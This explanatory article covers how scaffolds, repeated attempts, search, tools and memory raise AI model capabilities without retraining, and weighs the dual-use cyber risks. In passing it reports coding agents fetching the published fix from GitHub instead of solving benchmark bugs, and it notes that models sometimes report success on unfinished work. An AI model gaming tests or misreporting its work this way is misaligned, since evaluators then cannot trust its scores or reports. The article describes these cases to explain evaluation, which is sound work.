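# How Scaffolding, Search and Tools Raise AI Capabilities After Training, and the Dual-Use Risks

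## What are inference-time methods, and why are they called dual-use?

Inference-time methods are ways to get better results from a trained AI model while it runs, without changing the model itself. Someone might let the model try a problem fifty times, keep it working for hours, connect it to a web browser, or set several copies to work together. The model may then finish tasks that it failed before. "Dual-use" is an older term for research and technology that are useful but can also do serious harm. It applies to these methods because they are general. For example, software that helps a model repair a program can also help it look for the program's weak points.

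### From a single answer to an agent

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. During training, the developer runs the model on huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Running the finished model on someone's request is called inference, and the computation this takes is called inference compute.

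Models read and write tokens, which are word pieces numbered in the model's vocabulary. Every model has a context window, the most tokens it can read and write combined in one call. The model retains nothing between calls. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, writes in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that a bare model "answers one prompt and stops".

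Suppose a library's program for calculating late fees wrongly charges a day's fee when a book is returned on the due date. The librarian pastes the code into a chat window and asks the model for a fix. The model writes a corrected version without running it. If it misread the code, nobody will know until the librarian tries the new version.

A developer can also put the same model in a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and controls when it continues or stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The model cannot run the command itself,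 so the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. An agent is a model in a scaffold that acts, receives the result and acts again until it finishes or someone stops it.

In the library example, the agent opens the files and runs the program's tests, which are short checks that compare the calculated fee with the right one in a few known cases. One test fails, so the agent edits the code and runs the tests again. The edit overcorrects, making a book one day late free, and a test that used to pass now fails. That failure message goes into the prompt, and the agent uses it to make the next edit. All the tests then pass, and the agent reports that it is done. *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an article in the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, describes much the same sequence for an ordinary bug fix.

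The tests are a verifier, meaning anything that tells whether an attempt succeeded. With a verifier in hand, the scaffold can go further and make ten copies of the broken program, set an agent to work on each, and keep any copy that passes. The other nine can fail without harm, since the original is still there to copy. That makes this a resettable task, one where a failed attempt costs only compute. Without tests the scaffold must choose some other way, perhaps by taking the commonest answer or having a model act as judge, and a correct fix may sit unrecognised among the wrong ones. (Even a full set of passed tests shows only that the program is right in the cases somebody thought to test.)

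The weights were identical in all three versions of the story.

Writers do not yet agree on what "scaffold" means. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the two do not stay separate in practice, because the running software keeps rebuilding the instructions, and uses "harness" for both. The difference rarely matters for questions about what a model can do, and there the two words can be used interchangeably.

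### Four kinds of method

Surveys mostly classify these methods by how they spend inference compute. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, list parallel sampling, tree search, multi-turn correction and long chains of thought. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) divides them into parallel, sequential and hybrid methods. These categories suit reasoning problems, but agents also benefit from the tools and information they can access, so a fuller classification has four groups: more attempts and search, longer work, tools and memory, and the use of several agents.

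The ten copies of the library program are an example of "more attempts and search." The scaffold may make independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds then follows from simple probability. Or it may search, extending the partial solutions that look promising and dropping the rest.

Longer work means more steps within one attempt. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) tested this on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. One technique raised the cap on tool calls, from 15 up to 100 for one model. Another added more budget after the agent had given an answer and prompted it to keep exploring.

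Longer work is usually limited by the token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. Budgets can be far larger than context windows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on its main benchmarks, with models whose smallest window was 200,000 tokens. One reason for the gap is that the loop sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call reads 200,000, but the hundred calls together read about 10 million. Much of that reading requires less computation than the total suggests because, as Bolin explains, the provider can reuse earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. The other reason is context compaction, which replaces the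 older part of a long working history with a summary so that the agent can continue. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it once the history passed 130,000 tokens. Summaries lose detail, so an agent may have to find the same information again.

Tools and memory give the model information that its weights do not contain. A search engine supplies this morning's news, and a code interpreter supplies an exact result where the model alone would produce a plausible one. The agent also accessed the library's tests through a tool. Memory here means notes that the scaffold stores outside the context window and puts back into the prompt when they are relevant, possibly days later.

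In a multi-agent system, one agent, often called the orchestrator, hands parts of the job to sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own scaffold and context window, and returns a result. This would be unnecessary for the late-fee program, but for a program of a million lines it means that no single agent has to keep track of all the code. A team also uses more tokens than one agent, so it takes a careful experiment to tell whether an improvement came from the teamwork or just from the extra tokens.

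Real systems mix the four. McFadyen and colleagues combined large budgets and compaction with up to 999 submissions per attempt, and ran every model under two rules. Under one, the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and under the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. When a study supplies a larger budget and a better verifier at once, readers cannot tell which one improved the results.

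With this many settings, a test score depends on both the model and the set-up. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their elicitation simple and describe the result as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out. A larger token budget raised scores considerably on some benchmarks, including by about 12 percentage points on average on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but hardly at all on a medical one. Evaluators cannot tell from a low score at one budget whether the model lacks the ability or ran out of tokens.

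### Where fine-tuning begins

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. In principle, if the results improve but the weights stay the same, the improvement came from an inference-time method.

The literature does not always draw the line there. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of a study that the research group carried out with several partners, covers five categories of "post-training enhancement": tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Prompting, scaffolding and solution choice leave the weights alone. The data category consists of ways to produce better material for fine-tuning, so it falls on the other side. Tool use straddles the line, since a scaffold can describe a new tool in the prompt, or a developer can fine-tune the model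 until it uses the tool well. Any average over all five therefore says something about cheap improvement in general and less about inference-time methods in particular. (To add to the muddle, developers also use "post-training" for a stage of training proper, the one that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.)

Reasoning models are hard to classify because they use a lot of inference compute, but they learn to do so in training. Before answering, they write out a long chain of intermediate steps. Developers trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and adjusts its weights accordingly. The models came to produce long outputs that backtrack and search, "despite not being explicitly taught to do so", as *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) puts it.

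A reasoning model's ability to use extra compute is stored in its weights, but it uses that compute at inference. Whether a gain comes from an inference-time method is best judged by what the comparison holds fixed. Letting the same reasoning model think for longer is an inference-time method. Replacing an older model with a reasoning model is a change of model, even if most of the visible difference is that the new one thinks for longer. Methods outside the model can still be added to a reasoning model. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* notes that a scaffold can draw many samples from a model that already reasons at length, and predicts that this will remain worth doing. McFadyen and colleagues used both, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning in each call and millions across the whole attempt.

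Scaffolds can also be hard to separate from training. Hugging Face points out that companies design some models and harnesses together, and that a harness can run during training. A scaffold may therefore work well partly because the model was trained with it, and it could give a smaller gain with a different model.

### Two meanings of uplift

Capability uplift is the rise in what a fixed model can do when someone adds an inference-time method. For example, the library's agent with its tests can do more than the same model answering once. Human uplift is the rise in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with using the other resources available. A researcher can measure capability uplift with a benchmark and money for compute, but measuring human uplift requires participants, preferably assigned at random to work with or without the AI.

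People often quote evidence for one as if it were evidence for the other, which is easy to do because "uplift" has conflicting definitions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects them. The research organisation RAND defines uplift as any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tied uplift studies to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI has used "uplift" for changes in performance between versions of a model, with no person involved. McFadyen and colleagues, at the same UK institute, use it when a benchmark score rises with the token budget.

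Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, offer the most definite measure, though their name for it, "harmful capability uplift", joins the two ideas again. What they mean is human uplift: how much more harm a user could do with a model than with conventional tools. They express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone),

where the people working alone still have search engines and everything else they would normally use. They also want a third group, the AI working by itself. Suppose people alone complete 20% of a set of tasks, the AI alone 60%, and people with the AI 55%. Then U is 2.75, a large uplift. But the people added nothing to what the AI could do unaided, and slightly got in its way. A study without the AI-alone group would miss that.

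The ratio has weaknesses. It is the same for a rise from 1% to 5% as for a rise from 20% to 100%, though the risks are very different. It also becomes infinite when people score zero without the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for the closest scrutiny, because the AI has made possible something people could not do alone.

How much capability uplift becomes human uplift depends on the person and the task. A scaffold that doubles an agent's score does little for someone who cannot set it up or for an expert who never needed it, and it may not help with the hard part of a laboratory task. Vaccaro and colleagues list scaffolding and inference compute among the conditions that human studies should deliberately vary, which seems right because the size of the effect is an empirical question.

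*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a real flaw in a website plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. It took six hours. The case shows that this can happen, and it is quite possibly an example of human uplift. But it is easy to overlook that there was no second reporter with six hours and only a search engine for comparison. One published success also doesn't show how many similar attempts would fail.

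### One bug-finding agent, two users

An agent that looks for security flaws can use a scaffold to read source code, run an isolated copy of the program, and check whether a suspected flaw is real. A company can run this agent on its own product and repair the flaw it reports, but someone else can run it on the same product and use the same report to plan a break-in. The two runs may be identical, token for token, because the uses differ only after the report is delivered.

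The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is meant for defence or attack either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer planning to fix them or from an intruder who has obtained the code. When Anthropic announced its software-security project Glasswing, it wrote that the capabilities that make models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws.

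Once a vulnerability is found, defenders and attackers need somewhat different things. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes discovering a vulnerability from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. A defender can often repair the vulnerability without an exploit, but an attacker needs one, so a result about finding bugs is weaker evidence about attacks than it may seem. Some defenders also need exploits, such as the testers companies hire to break into their systems with permission. Attackers are already using inference-time methods. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google has seen both state-backed groups and criminals adopt multi-agent frameworks.

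Any capable model is dual-use, even without a scaffold, but inference-time methods also let people other than the developer increase what it can do. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas anyone with access to a finished one can write a scaffold for it or pay for more attempts. Epoch AI concluded that post-training enhancements in general are accessible to many more people than large-scale training is, so rules aimed only at the owners of the biggest computers will miss some of the progress. Money still matters because long runs and repeated attempts require more compute. McFadyen and colleagues therefore suggest looking at results for both large budgets, which show what a well-funded group could do, and small ones, which show what nearly anyone could do.

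Researchers test hacking ability on stand-ins for real targets. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the agent proves success by finding a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which researchers can safely test a whole attack. McFadyen and colleagues drew on a range called The Last Ones, which marks progress by 32 milestones. In their data, the agents worked through both kinds of test without a human operator, so a rising score is evidence of capability uplift. Measuring how much the same agent would add to what a particular attacker can already do would require a study with human participants.

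## How do more attempts, longer work and search raise the success rate?

Suppose an agent completes a certain task with probability p in one attempt, and every attempt starts afresh from the same point. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p = 5%, a single attempt nearly always fails. But the probability that twenty attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one succeeds about 64% of the time. With fifty-nine attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 95%, even though each attempt still has only a 5% chance.

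The attempts differ because a model picks each token partly at random. Developers set the amount of randomness with a number called the temperature. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's first Codex model, found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one model, it was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which makes up for some loss of quality when only one of them has to succeed.

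### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula holds for one task with one value of p. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average for a single attempt is again 5%, but with twenty attempts at each task it solves only 44% of them, and with a hundred it solves 50%. Further attempts don't raise the score because p is zero for the remaining tasks.

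Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, their set of 164 short programming problems, with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The chance of success in one attempt varied widely between problems. For three that the paper prints as examples, it was 90%, 17% and 0.5%. If it had been 28.8% for every problem, ten attempts at each would have solved about 97% of them.

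To measure pass@k, a researcher could make k attempts at each task and note whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues made n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With ten attempts, one of them correct, there are 252 groups of five. Half of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 50%. This method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula instead gives 41%. That shortcut is biased downwards because it is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice in one group.

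Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, went up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They use the word "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and they found that it often follows the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are both negative. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage climbs towards 100%. (Some later papers write the exponent as −b, in which case b has to be positive, or the curve would fall.)

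The paper's best-known result concerns SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. A curve of this form through those two points passes through roughly 32% at 10 attempts and 50% at 100, and would reach 65% at 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds 15 to 17 percentage points, but the first takes 9 extra attempts per bug and the third takes 900, so an extra attempt near the end adds about a hundredth as much as one near the beginning.

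This slow curve was somewhat puzzling, because the failure rate on any single task shrinks exponentially with k, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential fall on each of 128 mathematics problems. The average falls more slowly because the tasks differ in difficulty. After k attempts, an agent has solved nearly all the tasks where p is well above 1/k and hardly any where p is well below it. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore mostly adds tasks with a success chance between 1% and 0.1%, and the next tenfold increase mostly adds those between 0.1% and 0.01%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law if the number of very hard tasks thins out towards p = 0 in a particular way and, under mild conditions, only if it does.

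So the curve reflects the collection of tasks as much as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it is common partly because people deliberately build benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because neat patterns get more attention. Extrapolating it is also risky because the fitted curve always approaches 100%, whereas the agent with no chance on half its tasks stops at 50%, and no finite test can distinguish a chance of zero from a very small one. Brown and colleagues report that a family of older models solved none of a set of programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

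### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Coverage counts a task as solved if at least one attempt is correct, but a verifier still has to pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues show how much this selection matters with a further-trained version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. They then drew a hundred attempts per problem. Choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability raised the score to 44.5%. Running the benchmark's tests and choosing an attempt that passed raised it to 77.5%.

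When correct answers are rare, even a verifier with a low error rate can accept almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Suppose the agent with p = 5% is paired with a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 are right and pass, but so do 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so only 51% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change that proportion.

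The table gives the share of tasks that end with a correct, accepted answer if the scaffold stops at the first answer the checker accepts.

| Attempts allowed | All tasks at 5%, perfect checker | Half the tasks at 10%, half at 0%, perfect checker | All tasks at 5%, checker accepts 5% of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 45% |
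| 100 | 99% | 50% | 51% |

The last two columns are almost the same, but the outcomes are very different for the user. With a perfect checker and impossible tasks, the agent returns no answer half the time and the user knows it has failed, whereas with the faulty checker it returns a wrong answer that the checker has accepted.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set of tests to judge which programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the checker. Arithmetic alone would produce some of that pattern (at p = 1%, only 17% of the answers accepted by the checker in the example would be right), though Stroebl and colleagues also suspect that weaker models write more fragile code.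 In either case, if a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model cannot catch up however many attempts it makes.

They then scored a correct program as 1 and gave an accepted wrong one a penalty of between 0 and 8. Even ignoring the compute used, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model and a large penalty it could be zero, meaning the model was not worth using. The problems were short, with few tests each, and the effect came largely from those with poor tests, so the numbers are not a reliable guide to other work. The ceiling applies to any checker that sometimes passes wrong answers.

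Some checkers avoid the problem, such as proof checkers for formal languages like Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows. Rejecting a correct answer is also a less serious error than accepting a wrong one, because the agent can usually produce another correct answer. Brown and colleagues found that the official tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected at least one known-correct solution. Such rejections make success rarer but don't let wrong programs through.

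### Voting, selection and tree search

Many questions have no test to run, and the simplest substitute is majority voting, in which the scaffold keeps the model's most common final answer across many attempts. In the best-known form, self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, the model reasons its way to those answers by different routes. When the right answer comes up 30% of the time, a large vote will almost always be correct if no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, but almost always wrong if one comes up 40% of the time. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent on questions where its usual answer is right, but it can't pick out the rare correct answer that repeated attempts are good at producing. It also requires answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers better than essays or programs.

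Best-of-n selection makes n attempts, scores each one and keeps the highest. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good an answer is. In principle, this can find a correct answer even when it is rare, if the scorer recognises it. Brown and colleagues tried voting, selection and a combination of the two on mathematics problems with a small model from Meta. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest improvement in the share answered correctly by any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The scaffold was therefore missing more than half of the available correct answers, and a better scorer might have found more. Brown and colleagues also read 105 worked solutions that had reached the right answer on easier problems, and over 90% were sound throughout rather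 than lucky guesses.

Tree search applies the judging earlier, to unfinished work. In the standard example, Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, the scaffold has the model propose several next steps, evaluates them, continues from the promising ones and can back up from a dead end. This can raise the success rate without adding steps. Suppose a task has four steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Two complete attempts take eight steps and succeed at least once with probability 12%. If a checker can tell after each step whether it was right, the scaffold can use the same eight steps to try each stage twice, and it succeeds with probability 0.75^4, or 32%. All of that advantage comes from the checker. If the checker misjudges unfinished work, the search discards good beginnings and continues from bad ones.

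More recent evidence on search is mixed. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models, using mathematics-competition problems and graduate-level science questions. No method was best for every model and problem. One of them, beam search, keeps a fixed number of partial answers and extends them in parallel. Keeping more partial answers never helped, and for some models keeping more than two sharply reduced accuracy. This is a reason not to assume that more search is better. But this beam search kept the continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability, with no separate check of whether they were correct, so the result is weak evidence about searches that have a good checker at each step.

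### One long attempt or many short ones

Someone with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long attempt (serial compute) or many short ones (parallel compute). In a long attempt, the agent can build on its earlier ideas. Parallel attempts are independent, so neither useful ideas nor mistakes carry over from one to another.

Long attempts often fail because the agent carries its earlier mistakes forward. McFadyen and colleagues let agents keep submitting answers and stopped a run once the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. More than nine in ten unsuccessful runs on their mathematics, medical and software-repair benchmarks ended this way, well before the agents ran out of tokens. Telling agents whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with that feedback and 9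 without it. On the medical questions, some agents replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who read only the last answer would miss the better one.

The same study compared the two ways of spending directly, by taking the full budget for a task and dividing it among ten separate attempts. The share of tasks with at least one success rose on all five benchmarks in the comparison:

- by 28 points on the medical questions and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam
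- by 6 points on tasks at a computer's command line
- by about 3 points on software repair and on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Splitting the token budget across ten attempts helps most on questions that an agent answers without tools, because a short attempt is long enough for them. These gains somewhat overstate the practical benefit, since the comparison counts a success if any of the ten attempts is right, and a person with ten conflicting answers to a medical question has no sure way to tell which is correct. On software repair, splitting the budget helped only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because below that each attempt's share was too small to finish the job.

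Running more attempts in parallel has a limit that the pass@k formula hides, because p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, depends on how long each attempt may run. If a task takes a million tokens, an agent limited to 100,000 tokens per attempt has roughly zero chance of success, whether it tries ten times or a thousand. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the tokens used in the shortest successful run on each of 289 software and security tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rises nearly in proportion to human time, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but the trend means that a tight limit on the length of an attempt rules out the longest tasks first, however many attempts the agent gets.

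Newer models also seem to need restarts less. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gain from splitting was smaller for newer models on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did better with one long attempt, though this reversal could be chance because the set had only twelve problems. The overall trend fits the simple explanation that a model that notices and corrects its own errors gains less from starting over.

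Longer reasoning is not always more accurate, though. Agarwal and colleagues compared shorter and longer answers by the same model to problems of similar difficulty. On easy problems, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was right 95% of the time when its reasoning was short and 72% when it was long. On hard problems, another model, Qwen3-32B, was right 22% of the time with short reasoning and 45% with long. The comparison doesn't prove that cutting R1 off early would improve its answers, because its reasoning may be long partly because it hasn't found a solution. But it suggests that a scaffold choosing among R1's answers should prefer the short ones.

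Compute can also be used more efficiently. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose the method and amount of compute according to how hard each question was, and matched the results of best-of-n selection with less than a quarter of the compute. On questions where a small model already had some success, extra inference compute let it beat a model 14 times its size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) confirmed that the best strategy depends on the difficulty of the problem, and found that it also depends on the model and on the reward model that scores its steps. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a standard set of mathematics problems.

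This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models often cannot catch up at all. A small model can overtake a large one if it has some chance of producing the right answer and the scaffold has a good enough way to recognise it. If either condition is missing, the extra compute helps very little.

### Tasks that cannot be reset

Every calculation so far has assumed a resettable task, like repairing a copy of the library's program. Logging in to a site that locks the account after several wrong passwords is not resettable, and neither is changing the library's live system directly, where a bad fix charges real people the wrong fee. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led study of hacking agents, draw this distinction and allow only one attempt where the environment cannot be restored. (They call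 such environments "stateful". McFadyen and colleagues use the same word for any task where changes persist during an attempt, even if the next attempt starts clean.)

One attempt is the strict case. In a milder one, each failure has some chance of ending the matter, because an alarm goes off or the account locks. Suppose that chance is 20%, and p is still 5%. The probability of ever succeeding is then

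p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)), with q = 20%,

which comes to 21%, however many attempts the agent is prepared to make. On a resettable task the same agent would be almost certain to succeed in the end. Failures can also lower the odds without ending anything, for instance by damaging the files the agent needs or by making a human operator more watchful, and then p falls from one attempt to the next.

Many real jobs combine steps that can be retried with steps that can't be undone. A programmer can try a hundred fixes on a copy and then install one of them, and only the installation is irreversible. Testing on the copy helps to the extent that it resembles the original. Wei and colleagues make the same point about attackers. Where failed attempts have lasting effects, attackers would have to make their improvements beforehand and then succeed on the first try.

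Benchmarks are nearly always resettable, since researchers need to rerun them for the next model. A pass@k score therefore carries over to the real world only for tasks that allow k clean attempts. For other tasks, the single-attempt success rate, p, is the better guide, and improving it is worth more. On a resettable task, raising p from 5% to 10% roughly halves the number of attempts needed, but one could instead pay for more attempts. If each failure carries a 20% chance of being shut out, the same improvement raises the probability of ever succeeding from 21% to 36%. Spending more compute on extra attempts could not achieve this, because the 21% already assumes unlimited attempts until shutout.

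## What do tools, memory and teams of agents add?

Tools, memory and teamwork can raise p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which extra attempts do not change. They do this by making up for weaknesses in a model that works alone. Models calculate unreliably, have no information about events after their training, can read only a limited amount at once, and sometimes report success when the job is unfinished. An added component helps if it addresses the reason the agent was failing. This explains most of the conflicting results in recent studies, including several where a simpler agent did just as well.

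### One turn of the loop

Most agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022 and in which the model reasons before each action. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn roughly as

a = π(h), o = E(a), new h = h + (a, o).

Here h is the history so far, π the model, a its action, E the environment and o the observation that comes back.

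In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that starts each turn by assembling the prompt much as Codex does, but adds the model's current plan.

The model then usually requests a tool. Code execution makes up for unreliable arithmetic and lets the model check a result by writing a second program. Search tools make up for missing knowledge, but they can also let an agent look up the answer to the task it is being tested on. Liu and Han (2026) compared whole scaffolds in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and at first let their agents use the web while repairing real bugs. In 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

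*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of tools, planning instructions, memory, structured reasoning and self-evaluation. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how much they overlapped with the correct answer. On questions that require combining several facts, a small Llama model averaged 0.20 with tools and 0.04 without them, across all combinations of the other components. Using all five components never beat the best smaller set, and over ten repeats tools alone scored 0.23, compared with 0.18 for all five together. The tests used mostly small models limited to four steps, and the extra components made almost no difference for the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

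An error message goes back to the model like any other result, so a failed command doesn't end the run. Fan and colleagues' scaffold also checks each edited Python file and adds the findings to the result, so the agent sees a misspelt name at once instead of twenty steps later.

If the model never writes a final message, the scaffold has to stop the loop. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps, sent a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and ended the run after eight identical failures. A final message is only the model's report that it has finished, so some scaffolds also check the work by running tests or passing it to a second model. How well a check works depends on the information available to it. In Liu's tests, asking the small model to evaluate its own work after every step raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 22% to 33%, but lowered its score on the fact-combining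 questions from 0.23 to 0.19. This may be because a model can redo a sum, but gets no new evidence about a fact by rereading its own answer.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. The agent succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If it notices and fixes four in five of its errors, only 0.4% of steps stay wrong, and the success rate rises to 0.996^50, or about 82%. Over 200 steps, the success rates would be about 2% without the fixes and 45% with them. Feedback from tools matters so much on long tasks because it can help an agent catch its errors, and fixing four in five errors has the same effect as making one-fifth as many.

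The calculation assumes independence. A mistake at one step must make a mistake at the next no more likely, and the agent must have the same chance of catching every error. In practice, errors often share a cause. Imagine an agent with the same average error rate of 2% per step, except that all its errors come from the one run in ten where it misreads the task and then gets a fifth of its steps wrong. The other nine runs succeed, so its overall rate is 90%, much better than 36%. But mending four in five errors now raises the rate only to 91%, and even that is generous, since an agent that has misread the task is badly placed to notice what it is doing wrong. A fresh attempt, or a check by something that hasn't made the same misreading, would do more. (Both sums also leave out the extra steps that repairs take.)

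### Keeping the history short

On a long task, the agent's history outgrows the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, measured how much the scaffold's way of handling this matters. The test used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that people have checked. Every attempt used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, and had an eight-minute limit.

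The ordinary version of the scaffold kept the whole history and stopped the run when it filled the window. The altered version began shortening old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It left the newest four whole and cut the middle out of the others, more severely the older they were. No model wrote a summary. A simple detector also watched for stalled work, such as the same command failing repeatedly, and the scaffold then told the model to try something different. (The package included a few fixes for predictable command mistakes as well.)

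| Context window, in tokens | Tasks solved, ordinary scaffold | Tasks solved, altered scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the altered scaffold solved 34 tasks that the ordinary one failed, and failed 5 that the ordinary one solved. That net gain of 29 tasks recovered about half of the 59 lost when the small window reduced the number solved from 102 to 43. Almost no run filled the largest window, so there was nothing to recover there. The changes seem to have removed an obstacle without making the model any better at repairing code. The same changes also helped three other models without retuning. Devstral improved the most, from 22 solved tasks to 53.

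Part of the gain came from working longer. In the smallest window, the altered runs read 81 million prompt tokens and the ordinary runs read 38 million, because the altered runs kept going where the ordinary ones had stopped. Lewis ran each task once per version and did not test the components separately, so we don't know how much the shortening and the detector each contributed. A window of 20,480 tokens is also only about a tenth the size of the smallest in McFadyen and colleagues' study, though a task that takes millions of tokens will fill a large window too.

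Fan and colleagues compared several ways of shortening an agent's history, using four open models. Shortening raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of about 36 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but by less than 3 points with a 128,000-token window. Success rates differed little between methods. The cheapest method first replaced old tool results with short placeholders, then had the model write a summary only if the history was still too long.

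The experiment also tested a form of memory, storing the removed results outside the context window and giving the model a tool to retrieve them. The models hardly ever used it. Over 32 comparisons, the version with this tool did better in 15 and worse in 14. This is weak evidence about memory in general, because within a single task an agent can usually just open the file again. The experiment did not cover notes that an agent keeps for later tasks, which are harder to replace.

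### Plans, and the case for simpler tools

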